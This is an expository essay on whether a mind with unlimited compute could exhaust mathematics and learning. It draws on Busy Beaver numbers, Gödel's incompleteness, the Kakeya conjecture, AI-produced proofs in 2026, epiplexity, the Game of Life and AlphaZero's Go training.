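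For example, suppose the mind's temperature falls as t^(−2/5), where t is time, and the mind stays awake for a share of the time proportional to its temperature. On average it then thinks at a rate of t^(−4/5) and uses energy at a rate of t^(−6/5). From t = 1 onwards, its total energy use never exceeds 5 units, while its total thinking grows without limit, though very slowly. The total reaches 45 units of thought by t = 100,000 and only 495 by t = 10 billion. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present humanity could live forever on less energy than the Sun gives off in a day.

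Endless thinking is of little use to a mind that must keep erasing old memories to make room for new ones. Dyson found immortality with a finite memory unsatisfactory, and suggested storing information in a continuous quantity, such as the angle between two stars, which later generations could measure ever more precisely. The capacity of such a memory would grow only with the logarithm of time, but without limit.

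Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman (2000) answered Dyson in *Life, the Universe, and Nothing*. By then astronomers had found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If that continues, most matter will move permanently out of reach, so a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy. Space will also keep a faint temperature, around 10^−29 degrees above absolute zero, so the energy needed for each step of thought can't keep falling towards zero. A finite supply of energy therefore allows only a finite number of steps. Krauss and Starkman also doubted that the sleeping strategy would work without acceleration, since even an alarm clock uses energy, and added that a mind with a finite memory would eventually repeat its thoughts. Dyson later accepted their case against digital minds but thought an analogue one might survive if the expansion did not accelerate.

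On present evidence, Krauss and Starkman have the stronger case, because Dyson's scheme needs a universe that keeps cooling. A mind with unlimited compute and memory is therefore probably impossible in our universe. Whether such a mind would run out of mathematics doesn't depend on cosmology.

### Unlimited memory and fixed axioms

A mind with unlimited memory never has to repeat itself. It can list every theorem that follows from a fixed set of axioms by writing out all strings of symbols in order of length, checking which are valid proofs, and recording what each one proves. Each theorem appears after a finite number of steps.

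But if the axioms prove nothing false, this list contains only finitely many Busy Beaver values. Suppose it contained infinitely many. To find out whether a machine with n states stops, the mind could read down the list until it reached the value of BB(m) for some m that is at least n. It could then run the machine for BB(m) steps and know the answer. No program can do this for every machine, so the list can't contain infinitely many Busy Beaver values.

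The logician Kurt Gödel had already proved a more general result in 1931. His first incompleteness theorem applies to any axioms that a program can list, that are strong enough for basic arithmetic and that are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction. There is always some statement about whole numbers that such axioms neither prove nor refute. His second theorem identifies one statement they cannot prove, which is that they are consistent. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, sums up these results as a proof that mathematics can never have a "theory of everything".

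Busy Beaver numbers show roughly where the usual axioms of mathematics stop being sufficient. Nearly all ordinary mathematics follows from Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF. A programmer can build a machine that goes through every proof in ZF and stops if it finds a contradiction. If ZF could prove the value of BB for that machine's number of states, it could also prove that the machine never stops, and so that ZF is consistent, which is impossible by Gödel's second theorem. In 2016 the smallest known such machine had 748 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records one with 215, dated 21 October 2026, after several people, some using AI models, had reduced the number from 432 in under two weeks. ZF can determine BB(5) but not BB(215), and Aaronson has conjectured that it can't determine even BB(20).

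A mind that reaches this limit can add an axiom. The obvious choice is that ZF is consistent, which settles whether the 215-state machine halts. But the enlarged system can't prove its own consistency, so it has a limit too. There is already a 493-state machine whose halting can't be settled by a much stronger set theory, one with axioms about enormous infinite sets.

The mind can't calculate which axioms to add. It might add the opposite axiom, that ZF is *inconsistent*. If ZF is in fact consistent, this axiom is false, but adding it will never produce a contradiction, because ZF can't refute it. The axiom implies that a contradiction can be proved in ZF. Even with unlimited compute, the mind could search for such a proof forever without discovering its mistake, because it could never rule out a proof longer than those it had already checked.

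Turing tried to make the choice more systematic in 1939 by adding one consistency axiom after another, and continuing even after infinitely many rounds. He found that, for every machine that never stops, this process can prove that it never stops. But somebody has to choose how to describe the infinite series of rounds, and choosing the right description is as hard as working out whether the machine stops. Knowing a Busy Beaver value would also help. BusyBeaverWiki credits Oscar Cunningham with observing that basic arithmetic plus the correct value of BB(215) would prove ZF consistent, but the mind would still need some way to know that the value was correct.

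Gödel thought mathematicians could judge a new axiom partly by its consequences, such as how many checkable results it yields and how much it shortens known proofs. If he was right, a mind with unlimited compute would still have new axioms to judge, and its judgements could turn out wrong.

### Answers from an oracle

A halting oracle, which correctly says whether any ordinary program stops, would remove this difficulty. To find BB(n), the mind would ask about every n-state machine, discard those that never stop and run the rest. It could also answer many famous questions with one query each. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A machine with 25 states stops only if the conjecture is false.

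In September 2026 Joseph Shunia described a similar machine with 120 states for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Two months later, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a more general form of the hypothesis (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*), so the 120-state machine never stops. An oracle could have given that answer in one word, but without any explanation. Alpöge's proof runs to 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code and may contain ideas that work elsewhere. A mind that relied on its oracle might know far more than one that looked for proofs, but understand less of what it knew.

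It would not run out of questions either. Programs that can consult the oracle have a halting problem of their own, and Turing's argument shows that none of them can solve it. A stronger oracle could solve that problem, but not the halting problem for programs that consult the stronger oracle, and so on without end.

Aaronson's *Striking new Beeping Busy Beaver champion* gives an example of the second level. A machine beeps whenever it enters one chosen state. The Beeping Busy Beaver number for n states is the latest step at which any n-state machine gives its last beep, leaving out machines that beep forever. After each beep, a mind with a halting oracle can find out whether there will be another by asking whether a program that runs the machine and stops at the next beep would ever halt. If there is a last beep, the mind will eventually reach it. If the machine beeps forever, the answer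 is yes each time, but the mind never learns that the answers will stay the same, so it is in the same position as a mind without an oracle watching Antihydra.

### From inexhaustible to interesting

So mathematics cannot be used up, at least by a mind with enough memory. Dyson took Gödel's theorem to show this and hoped that physics would turn out to be inexhaustible too. Yudkowsky wanted the stronger conclusion that there is an endless supply of deep insights, each learnable and none reducible to the ones before it. He argued that since Busy Beaver numbers grow faster than any compact description can capture, each winning machine seems to do something new and interesting. With infinite time, a mind would eventually find every winner, though it would never be certain that it had. He called the argument suggestive but not conclusive.

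Part of the argument is sound. No finite set of designs can account for all the winners if each design is a recipe for building machines of any size that always stop. Otherwise, a program could build the machines, run them and print every BB(n), which no program can do. So whatever designs of this kind are known, some larger winners will fit none of them. But we might learn nothing from those winners, since each could be an accident of one machine that doesn't help with the next.

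An uncomputable object may offer nothing to understand, even when knowing it would be valuable. One example is Ω, Gregory Chaitin's name for the probability that a computer program stops if its binary digits are chosen by coin tosses. No program can print all of Ω's digits, and a fixed set of true axioms settles only finitely many of them. A mind that ran every program side by side could keep improving an estimate of Ω, and each digit of the estimate would eventually stop changing, but the mind couldn't tell when. Ω is like the Busy Beaver numbers in all these ways, but its digits are random, so a mind that collected them would find no pattern. They would still be very useful, because the first n digits contain enough information to settle whether any program of up to n bits stops.

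The case for Busy Beaver machines has to rest on the machines themselves, and the evidence from them is mixed. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) describes how Katelyn Doucette, a student, noticed a six-state machine that ran for an extraordinarily long time by a different mechanism from the champion's. Others then looked for similar machines, and mxdys soon found one that broke the record. This is learning in the full sense, because Doucette's discovery made the next one easier. But general methods had settled all but 13 of more than 181 million five-state machines. BusyBeaverWiki lists nine hard six-state machines that almost certainly never stop, and describes all of them as Antihydra, Space Needle or relatives of one of the two. As with scrambled Rubik's Cubes, there are far fewer lessons than problems. People have also studied only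 the smallest machines closely, which tells us little about the infinitely many larger ones.

One reader of *Complex Novelty* asked what "UTILITY" there was in solving BB(254). The number was presumably picked at random, but in October 2026 somebody found a 254-state machine that stops only if ZF, the usual foundation of mathematics, contains a contradiction. Anyone who knew BB(254) and had unlimited compute could find out whether ZF is consistent and whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. In the introduction to *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson guesses that the first hundred values alone encode "a huge portion of all interesting mathematical truth". That could be good news for a mind that wants to keep learning, but it could also mean that most of the interest comes early and that the infinitely many values after the hundredth add little except size.

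The same reader was horrified by the thought of spending eternity on theorems that made life no easier, "like Sysiphus". Racheline, the Busy Beaver hunter who connected Antihydra to the Collatz conjecture, told Quanta Magazine that the best reason to do mathematics is that it's fun, and added, "There will always be something new to do." The theorems of Gödel and Turing support the claim that there will always be something new, but they could not have persuaded the reader that fun is the best reason to do mathematics.

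## The Kakeya problem: why some mathematics keeps leading to more

In 1917 the Japanese mathematician Sōichi Kakeya asked how little area a needle needs to reverse direction on a flat surface. The needle is one unit long, has no thickness, and can slide as well as rotate. Gödel's and Turing's theorems guarantee that mathematics will always have unanswered questions, but not that answering one will help with another. Kakeya's puzzle has kept leading to new questions for more than a century.

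### From a needle to waves

A needle of length 1 that spins about its midpoint sweeps out a disc with an area of about 0.79. The needle can also turn around inside a three-pointed curve called a deltoid, which has half that area, and for a while this seemed to be the smallest area possible. In the 1920s Abram Besicovitch showed that there is no smallest area, because for any area, however tiny, some shape of that size lets the needle turn.

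A needle sliding along its own length covers no area. To move onto a parallel line one unit away, it can turn by a hundredth of a radian (just over half a degree), slide about 100 units along the slanting line, and turn back. The two turns together sweep out about 0.01 square units, and a smaller turn with a longer slide would sweep out even less. Besicovitch's construction cuts a triangle into thin slivers and shifts them so that they overlap heavily. The needle turns a little inside one sliver, moves to the next by a long slide, and repeats the process.

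If the needle doesn't have to move between positions, a set can contain a needle in every direction and still have zero area. Mathematicians therefore turned to dimension, a finer measure of size, to study these "Kakeya sets". If we replace each needle in three-dimensional space with a thin tube and then halve the thickness of every tube, the total volume falls by half for a set of dimension 2 and by about 29 per cent for a set of dimension 2.5. The Kakeya conjecture is that the dimension is always 3, so halving the thickness removes at most a sliver of the volume, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025). In n-dimensional space, the conjectured dimension is n.

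Around 1970, Charles Fefferman used Besicovitch's example to settle a well-known problem in a different subject, Fourier analysis, which breaks signals down into simple waves. The subjects are connected because a wave can travel as a narrow beam, and the path of a beam is a thin tube. Beams pointing in different directions can build up where their tubes overlap, so a very small Kakeya set would provide a way to concentrate many beams in very little space. Larry Guth, who has surveyed the subject, explains that this idea connects several open problems about waves to the size of Kakeya sets. One of them, Stein's restriction conjecture, would imply the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension.

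### Three dimensions in 2025, every dimension in 2026

Roy Davies proved the conjecture for the plane in a couple of pages, but the three-dimensional case took half a century. In 2014 Nets Katz and Terence Tao laid out a programme for attacking it, and in 2022 Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl used that programme to handle one difficult class of Kakeya sets. Wang and Zahl finished the three-dimensional case in 2025. According to UBC Mathematics' *Josh Zahl and Hong Wang Prove the Kakeya Conjecture in Three Dimensions*, their proof builds on the work of several earlier mathematicians and should supply tools for related problems about waves and about quantities that change in space and time.

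The proof did not extend directly to four or more dimensions, so those cases remained open, as did the stronger conjectures about waves. One of these is the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. A circular ripple that closes in on its centre produces a high peak, but only for a moment. Sogge conjectured that extreme focusing is always brief, so a wave averaged over a stretch of time is much less concentrated than at its most focused instant. Roughly speaking, if a Kakeya set could have too small a dimension, beams sent along its needles would stay crowded together for longer than the conjecture allows.

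Guth, Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019. According to 凤凰网's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), a Chinese news report, an OpenAI model proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026 by introducing a new auxiliary equation. This result implies Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, and the 2025 theorem is now a special case.

It is too early to know what new questions this answer will lead to. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and describes recruiting outside experts to organise groups that will study them. Mathematicians still have to find out why the auxiliary equation works and whether it has other uses.

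In another result from the same announcement, OpenAI's model disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a certain kind of logic puzzle takes exponentially more steps as the number of variables grows. Hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard too. 张 (2026) reports in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* that researchers now have to ask how much faster such problems can be solved, and that finding methods that are faster in practice will take much more work.

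### Mathematics and speedrunning

While reading about Kakeya's problem and its generalisations, Gwern Branwen began to find the research odd. Mathematicians seemed never to run out of puzzles, because they could always add a rule to one they had solved. Branwen's *The Unreasonable Selectiveness of Mathematics* compares this with speedrunning, which is finishing video games as fast as possible. Speedrunners who can beat *Super Mario 64* in a few minutes then attempt it without jumping. Somebody used six years of processor time to search for the perfect way through a level of *Breakout*. Speedrunners will never run out of challenges either, but Branwen knows of no speedrunning breakthrough that has been important to science or engineering.

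Branwen's explanation is that mathematical results get reused. A speedrunner may discover that a number overflows at one spot in a game and flings the character across the map, but the next game will have different bugs, so the discovery doesn't transfer. The underlying rules are often no deeper than rock-paper-scissors, and anyone can work them out from scratch. Whole numbers are also simple, but they have consequences that are hard to work out and matter in many places. For instance, the difficulty of factoring large numbers helps determine whether a spy agency can read people's email.

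Branwen therefore likens mathematics to a programming language's standard library, the collection of ready-made code that saves programmers from writing everything themselves. A theorem that takes 50 pages to prove but saves ten pages in each of a hundred later papers would save 950 pages overall. The results that earn the most recognition also lead to further results that shorten proofs.

Nobody can reliably tell in advance which results those will be, so Branwen thinks mathematicians have come to choose well through something like evolution. They bet their careers on particular topics and methods. Most of these bets fail, and students imitate the people who succeeded. Over generations, this gives mathematicians a sense of which problems are beautiful or elegant, even if they can't justify it. Funders and governments select in a similar way, but more slowly, by withdrawing support when nothing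 useful emerges for decades.

Selection matters because almost all mathematical facts are brute facts, with no explanation shorter than themselves. Counting binary strings shows why. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2^(n−10) descriptions more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have such a description, whatever language the descriptions are in. Branwen thinks we lose nothing by ignoring brute facts, since we couldn't recognise the useful ones in advance and they would not come up again.

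The essay offers no measurements, and the Kakeya problem supports it less than it first appears to, because nobody writes surveys of the puzzles from 1917 that led nowhere. Branwen's account allows for many such puzzles, so the Kakeya problem's history fits it, but we can't conclude from that history that a typical problem leads to more.

A mind with unlimited compute would have less use for the library, which is valuable mainly for the work it saves. Branwen mentions that mathematicians once worked hard on tables of logarithms and stopped when software could produce any entry on demand. With unlimited compute, much more of mathematics would become unnecessary in the same way. A faster method for solving logic puzzles would be no use to a mind that could try every possibility without effort. But no finite amount of checking would establish the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns infinitely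 many sets and tubes, however thin. Theorems of this kind would still be worth having, because they settle infinitely many cases at once.

### Whether better ways of thinking run out

Kaarel Hänni's *an advent of thought* extends the argument from theorems to methods of thinking. Hänni calls an endeavour infinite if more novelty lies ahead than behind, however much progress anyone has made. An endless list of tasks isn't enough, because someone who presses a button every morning for a reward always has more presses to come but soon meets nothing new. A reader suggested a trickier case, a game with infinitely many equally novel puzzles that awards half a point for the first, a quarter for the second, and so on. After ten puzzles, a player has 99.9 per cent of the available points. Whether the game is nearly over depends on whether the player cares about points or puzzles.

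Hänni starts from the claim that mathematics is infinite in this sense. In *infinitude spreads*, one of the essay's notes, Hänni adds that working out how to pursue an infinite endeavour is also infinite. Working out how to do mathematics is part of working out how to think, so a mind can always find a better way to think. For example, someone who has learned linear algebra thinks directly in vectors instead of lists of numbers. Hänni expects changes like this to continue indefinitely.

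The argument depends mostly on the first step, and Hänni admits giving little justification for it. The evidence is mainly a common impression among people who know mathematics that more remains to be understood than anyone has understood so far. The proof that no set of axioms exhausts mathematics adds little support, because it doesn't guarantee that what remains is significant. The second step is nearly true by definition, since Hänni also proposes calling an endeavour infinite only if no finite procedure for pursuing it would be satisfactory.

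Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that one finite learning algorithm can find all these improvements, even if they never end. He believes that human genes build such an algorithm into the brain. It has adjustable settings, such as how often a person must see B follow A before expecting B after A, and different settings make different subjects easier to learn. Byrnes doesn't think the choice of settings matters much. With ideal settings, AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, might have needed 20 million games instead of 40 million, saving only about 12 hours.

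Hänni answered that adult mathematicians rely on far more than a newborn brain contains. If people can reprogram themselves into better and better systems for doing mathematics, the original algorithm no longer explains how they do it. Another commenter pointed out that nobody has written down the brain's algorithm, and that no amount of evidence would lead a chimpanzee to general relativity. If people have a similar blind spot, they couldn't notice it.

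For a mind with unlimited compute and memory, part of Byrnes's claim is certainly true. A short program can list every theorem that follows from a fixed set of axioms, and it never has to change. Such a mind would also gain less from the good ideas that Hänni compares to "compute multipliers", because its compute is already unlimited. But the program can't choose new axioms, and it treats the Kakeya conjecture and the sum of two random numbers alike. If such a mind could improve its thinking endlessly, it would probably do so by getting better at judging axioms and choosing questions. Neither Hänni nor Byrnes shows whether that improvement has an end.

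### Who chose the questions in October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts in which an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 open problems, roughly one in eleven of the 4,000 or so it was given. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 per cent. Each result took, on average, the equivalent of three hours of computing on a ChatGPT Pro subscription. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14.

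People had also chosen the goals of OpenAI's earlier projects. In September its model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), that project began when OpenAI researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They set roughly 10,000 agents to work on the remaining ones, at a cost of millions of dollars. A month earlier, another OpenAI model had solved ten well-known problems. Existing models had been able to solve some of the same problems for a while, but nobody had asked them to. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed that these models could do so once people pointed them in the right direction.

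The October release annoyed some mathematicians. The Association for Human Mathematics complained in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) imagined the mathematician G. H. Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose strange identities nobody had asked for. The comparison fits the model less well, because Ramanujan chose his own problems.

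This fits the motivation claim, since greater capacity made the model better at the tasks people gave it. But it is weak evidence, because the model was given a list of problems and nobody found out what it would have done without one.

The release also complicates Branwen's picture of a library, because at first almost nobody could understand the new papers. One of the proofs settled the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years, and told him that this one read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". Aaronson has no doubt that once mathematicians understand the ideas in all 372 papers, they will use them to do new things. Until then, mathematicians can use the results to shorten their own proofs only if they are willing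 to cite a theorem without knowing why it is true.

In September, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) asked in *After Math* whether mathematics was about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. The Kakeya problem suggests that mathematics differs from these games. The rules of chess fix in advance what there is to solve, but nobody in 1917 was asking about the dimension of Kakeya sets or about local smoothing. A machine that answered all of today's questions would not have answered the new ones that those answers lead people or machines to ask.

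### Whether machines can judge what matters

Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, describe the mathematics people care about as a small ribbon within the universe of everything provable. They illustrate the size of that universe with what they call a silly example, which joins every pair of statements in a small true set with "and", then does the same with the results. Starting from ten statements, five rounds produce about 10^32 new ones, all true but uninteresting.

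They propose ten criteria for a machine that discovers mathematics on its own. Besides proving theorems, the machine must invent definitions, select a few of its results as especially interesting, give reasons for the selection, and plan a research programme. It must also keep finding something new each time it adds its discoveries to what it knows and starts again. The October manuscripts show how well a model can prove things, but people had made the selection for it. Other researchers have trained systems on problems the systems invent themselves, with mixed results.

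Barkeshli and colleagues suggest one way to automate the selection, which is to score a theorem by how much it shortens the proofs of others. This is close to Branwen's idea of a good library. A mind with unlimited compute could calculate this score exactly for any finite collection. It could list every theorem with a proof of up to a million symbols, add each in turn to its axioms, and see how much shorter the other proofs became. But almost everything on the list would be as pointless as the chains of "and", and a theorem that shortened a trillion worthless proofs would score higher than one that shortened ten important ones. So the mind would first have to decide which theorems it cared about.

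Scoring theorems against what mathematicians already know avoids this difficulty but favours the short term. In 1917 the needle problem would probably have scored badly, since its uses in the study of waves were half a century away. Barkeshli and colleagues also suspect that the history of mathematics depends partly on chance, as the history of life does. If so, many other ribbons might have been just as rewarding, and no calculation would single out ours.

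So far people have done most of the judging. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a flat arrangement can be exactly one unit apart. According to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt called it the first autonomous AI result that he found "exciting in itself". Machines can produce results that interest an expert, but here Erdős had picked the question and Litt judged the answer exciting. In a conversation that OpenAI hosted in March 2026, Tao and Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that frontier research still depended on human judgement, creativity and careful goal-setting. The proofs since then have weakened the claim about creativity more than the claim about goal-setting.

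Branwen made a similar distinction in 2025, likening language models to students who have solved every textbook exercise but never had to think of a problem. Branwen's complaint that models contributed no new ideas is out of date. It is less clear whether they can find problems worth solving, but Branwen expected this to be easier than it sounds, because mathematicians acquire taste quickly and often do important work when young, and the feedback that shaped their taste was too sparse to teach anything complicated. Taste may consist of only a few broad principles, which models may already have.

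A mind with perfect taste of this kind could predict which questions lead to more, but it might not want to use that skill. One reader of Hänni's essay remarked that mathematics looks finite to a mind trying to secure its future in a conflict, but infinite to one that has secured its future and wants to enjoy it.

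## The Game of Life and Go: what is left to learn when computing is free

People often study a system because they can't calculate everything it will do. If they could, they might have no use for what they had learned. The Game of Life, introduced by the mathematician John Conway in 1970, is simple enough to show exactly which knowledge a mind with unlimited compute could do without.

### Gliders as a way to save computing

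The Game of Life runs without players on an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead. In each generation, the same rule applies to every cell at once. A live cell with two or three live neighbours, counting diagonals, stays alive. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. Every other cell is dead in the next generation.

Some patterns, such as a two-by-two block, never change, and others alternate between two shapes. The glider is a group of five live cells that regains its shape every four generations, one cell further along a diagonal, even though movement isn't part of the rule. Richard Guy noticed it while helping Conway trace by hand what a five-cell pattern called the R-pentomino turns into. The R-pentomino takes 1,103 generations to settle down, and six gliders escape along the way.

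Simulating a lone glider for 4,000 generations on a board of 2,000 by 2,000 cells would take 16 billion cell updates. Anyone who knows that a glider moves one cell diagonally every four generations can divide 4,000 by four and answer that it will be 1,000 cells further along its diagonal. On a busier board, they would also need to know what happens when gliders hit things. For example, two gliders that hit a block in the right way pull it towards where they came from, and three can push it away.

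A mind with unlimited compute could do the 16 billion updates and get the exact answer on any board, however crowded, without finding out that gliders exist. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* to help explain a measure of how much an observer with limited computing time can learn from data.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

The measure splits a description of some data into two parts. The first is a model, a program that gives every possible outcome a probability. The second is the information someone with the model would still need to reconstruct the data. If the model gives the actual outcome a probability p, the second part takes log₂(1/p) bits, so an outcome with a probability of one in eight requires three bits.

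For example, suppose somebody records a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. Under a model in which the coin is fair, specifying the tosses takes a million bits. Including the bias makes the model slightly longer but reduces this to about 469,000 bits. The best model minimizes the total of its own length and the bits needed to specify the tosses.

Finzi and colleagues add a time limit, T, and consider only programs that can calculate a probability, or produce a random sample, within T steps. Let P* be the program among these that gives the shortest total for a source of data X. The epiplexity of X, written S_T(X), is the length of P* in bits, and it measures the structure the observer can use. The time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), is the average of log₂(1/P*(X)), and it measures what still looks random. The biased coin has very little epiplexity and about 469,000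 bits of entropy, however long the observer spends on it.

A longer time limit allows every program that a shorter one does, so the total can only fall or stay the same, although either part can behave differently. Encryption software, for instance, can stretch a random 128-bit key into a million digits that, as far as anyone knows, no practical program can distinguish from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that such digits have almost the maximum entropy for a realistic observer and next to no epiplexity. A mind with unlimited compute could try all 2^128 keys. Its best model would be the short program that does the stretching, which leaves only the 128 bits of the key to specify. The mind would eliminate nearly all the randomness while learning very little.

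In the Game of Life, an observer with little computing time needs a long model that covers gliders, blocks and the results of their collisions. With enough time, the best model is the rule, which is a few lines long. If the observer also knows the starting pattern, nothing remains to specify, so both epiplexity and entropy are close to zero. Finzi and colleagues expect that on larger and larger boards, the list of patterns useful to an observer with limited time would grow without limit, but they have not proved it.

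Researchers have since turned an approximation of epiplexity into a goal for training neural networks, as *Compositional Objectives* (2026) describes.

### What networks learned from one-dimensional worlds

Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on simpler relatives of the Game of Life, in which the cells form a single row. A cell's next value, 0 or 1, depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. They trained neural networks to take a row of 64 cells and predict its state 48 steps later. To estimate epiplexity, they had a second network learn from the first and added up the information the second network needed at each stage of training.

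| Rule | A cell's next value | Entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the opposite of its left neighbour's | low | low |
| 30 | its left neighbour's if the cell and its right neighbour are both 0, otherwise the opposite | high | low |
| 54 | changes if at least one neighbour is 1 | medium | high |

Rule 15 reverses every value and moves the row one place to the right at each step. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, so the row has only shifted by 48 places. The networks learned this quickly. They made no progress on rule 30, but on rule 54 they kept improving as they received more compute. The three rules are equally short, so a rule's length is a poor guide to how much a limited observer can learn from it.

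These results depend on what is difficult for neural networks. An ordinary program could run any of the three rules for 48 steps with 3,072 cell updates, in a tiny fraction of a second. The networks had to predict the final values directly, with at most nine layers of calculation. The strict definition allows any program that is fast enough, so even a modest time limit would leave almost no epiplexity or entropy in any of the three. But nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues had to use networks instead.

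In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues had networks predict the row after 64 steps of rule 54, either directly or in stages, by writing out the row after every fourth step. Below a certain amount of compute, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose with compute. The researchers think the networks predicting directly were learning to recognise more of the patterns that travel along the row and collide. Above that amount, the networks that worked in stages suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had found the rule and were running it.

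This is the most direct evidence here that more compute can leave a learner with less to learn, but it comes from a single rule, and Finzi and colleagues consider it unusual. They expect more compute to reveal more structure in ordinary data such as text. From published measurements of how language models improve, they calculate that epiplexity at first grows roughly as the 0.19th power of compute, so ten times the compute yields about 55 per cent more. The growth then levels off because even an infinitely large network has a limited amount of text to learn from. By the same formulas, doubling the amount of text raises the maximum epiplexity by about 65 per cent.

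The richness claim would lead us to expect that ceiling, at least for neural networks trained in the usual way. But Finzi and colleagues mention that a mind that could search all programs could conceivably find a much simpler model of natural data by simulating the laws of physics, though no physical observer could do that much computation.

Unlimited compute also doesn't reveal information hidden from an observer. In another test, Finzi and colleagues hid up to five of the 32 starting values from networks that had to predict a row after four steps of rule 30. With h values hidden, the prediction error settled at h bits, and the compute needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h, as if the network were trying all 2^h possibilities. A mind with unlimited compute could try them all, but it would still start with h bits of uncertainty.

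### Why Go comes to an end

Go has simple rules too, but unlike the endless Game of Life it is finite, so there is a limit to what anyone can learn about winning it. This is easier to see in a smaller game, where two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player facing one or two stones wins at once. A player facing three loses, because any move leaves one or two. With four or five, the player can win by leaving three, and six is a loss again.

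Working backwards from the end in this way gives the best move in every position of any finite game without chance or hidden information. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) notes that chess is far too large for today's computers to solve this way, and Go is larger still. Each of the board's 361 points can be empty, black or white, so there are up to 3^361 (about 1.7 × 10^172) arrangements. If the rules forbid endless repetition, a mind with unlimited compute could finish the calculation. It would then know how to play Go perfectly and could not improve with further study.

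People can know a game's outcome without knowing how to achieve it. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) gives the usual terms. A game is ultra-weakly solved if somebody knows the result of perfect play, weakly solved if they know a strategy that achieves this result from the starting position, and strongly solved if they know the best move in every position.

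Chomp is an example of the first kind. The players take turns choosing a square from a rectangular grid, which removes that square and everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. On any board with more than one square, the first player can always win. Suppose the first player starts by taking only the bottom-right square. If the second player has a winning reply, the first player could have started with that move instead, because it would also have removed the bottom-right square. The proof works for boards of every size, but it doesn't show which first move wins.

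Othello has a solution of the second kind. *Othello is Solved* (2023) describes a program that never loses. It looks up its moves in a table of results while more than 36 squares are empty, then uses an existing program to search the rest of the game. Calculating the table took a supercomputer, but the finished program doesn't need general principles of strategy.

### What AlphaZero learned instead

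AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, could not search the whole game of Go, so it had to learn what makes a position good. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. Given a board position, a neural network assigns each possible move a probability and predicts who will win. Before each move in training, the program uses these estimates to guide 800 simulated continuations. After the game, training adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to those produced by the search, and its predictions closer to the actual result. The program then uses the improved network in the next games.

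DeepMind's AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go in 34 hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to play the games and another 64 to train its network. Within eight hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the earlier DeepMind program that played the champion Lee Sedol. Its rating then rose more slowly, and by the end of training it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero, its immediate predecessor, by 60 games to 40. Its progress may have slowed because its network or training method had reached a limit, so the slowdown does not show that AlphaZero was close to perfect play.

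The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and so could a program that works backwards from the end of the game. AlphaZero's network contains tens of millions of adjustable numbers. Finzi and colleagues explain the difference as they do for gliders: the network stores knowledge that makes most of the search unnecessary. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second and the conventional program Stockfish examined 70 million, yet AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games. It also learned, without being taught, the 12 openings that human players use most. With unlimited compute, the short program would play at least as well without needing to learn any openings.

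What a limited learner picks up this way can help it with other tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of online chess games. Some networks saw the moves and then the final position, and others saw the final position first. The second order is harder, because the network has to guess how the game led to a position it has already seen, and it produced more epiplexity. After a little further training, the networks that saw the final position first were no better than the others at chess puzzles but clearly better at judging which side was ahead. A mind with unlimited compute would not need this head start, because it could work out each new task of this kind from scratch.

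### How close such programs come to perfect play

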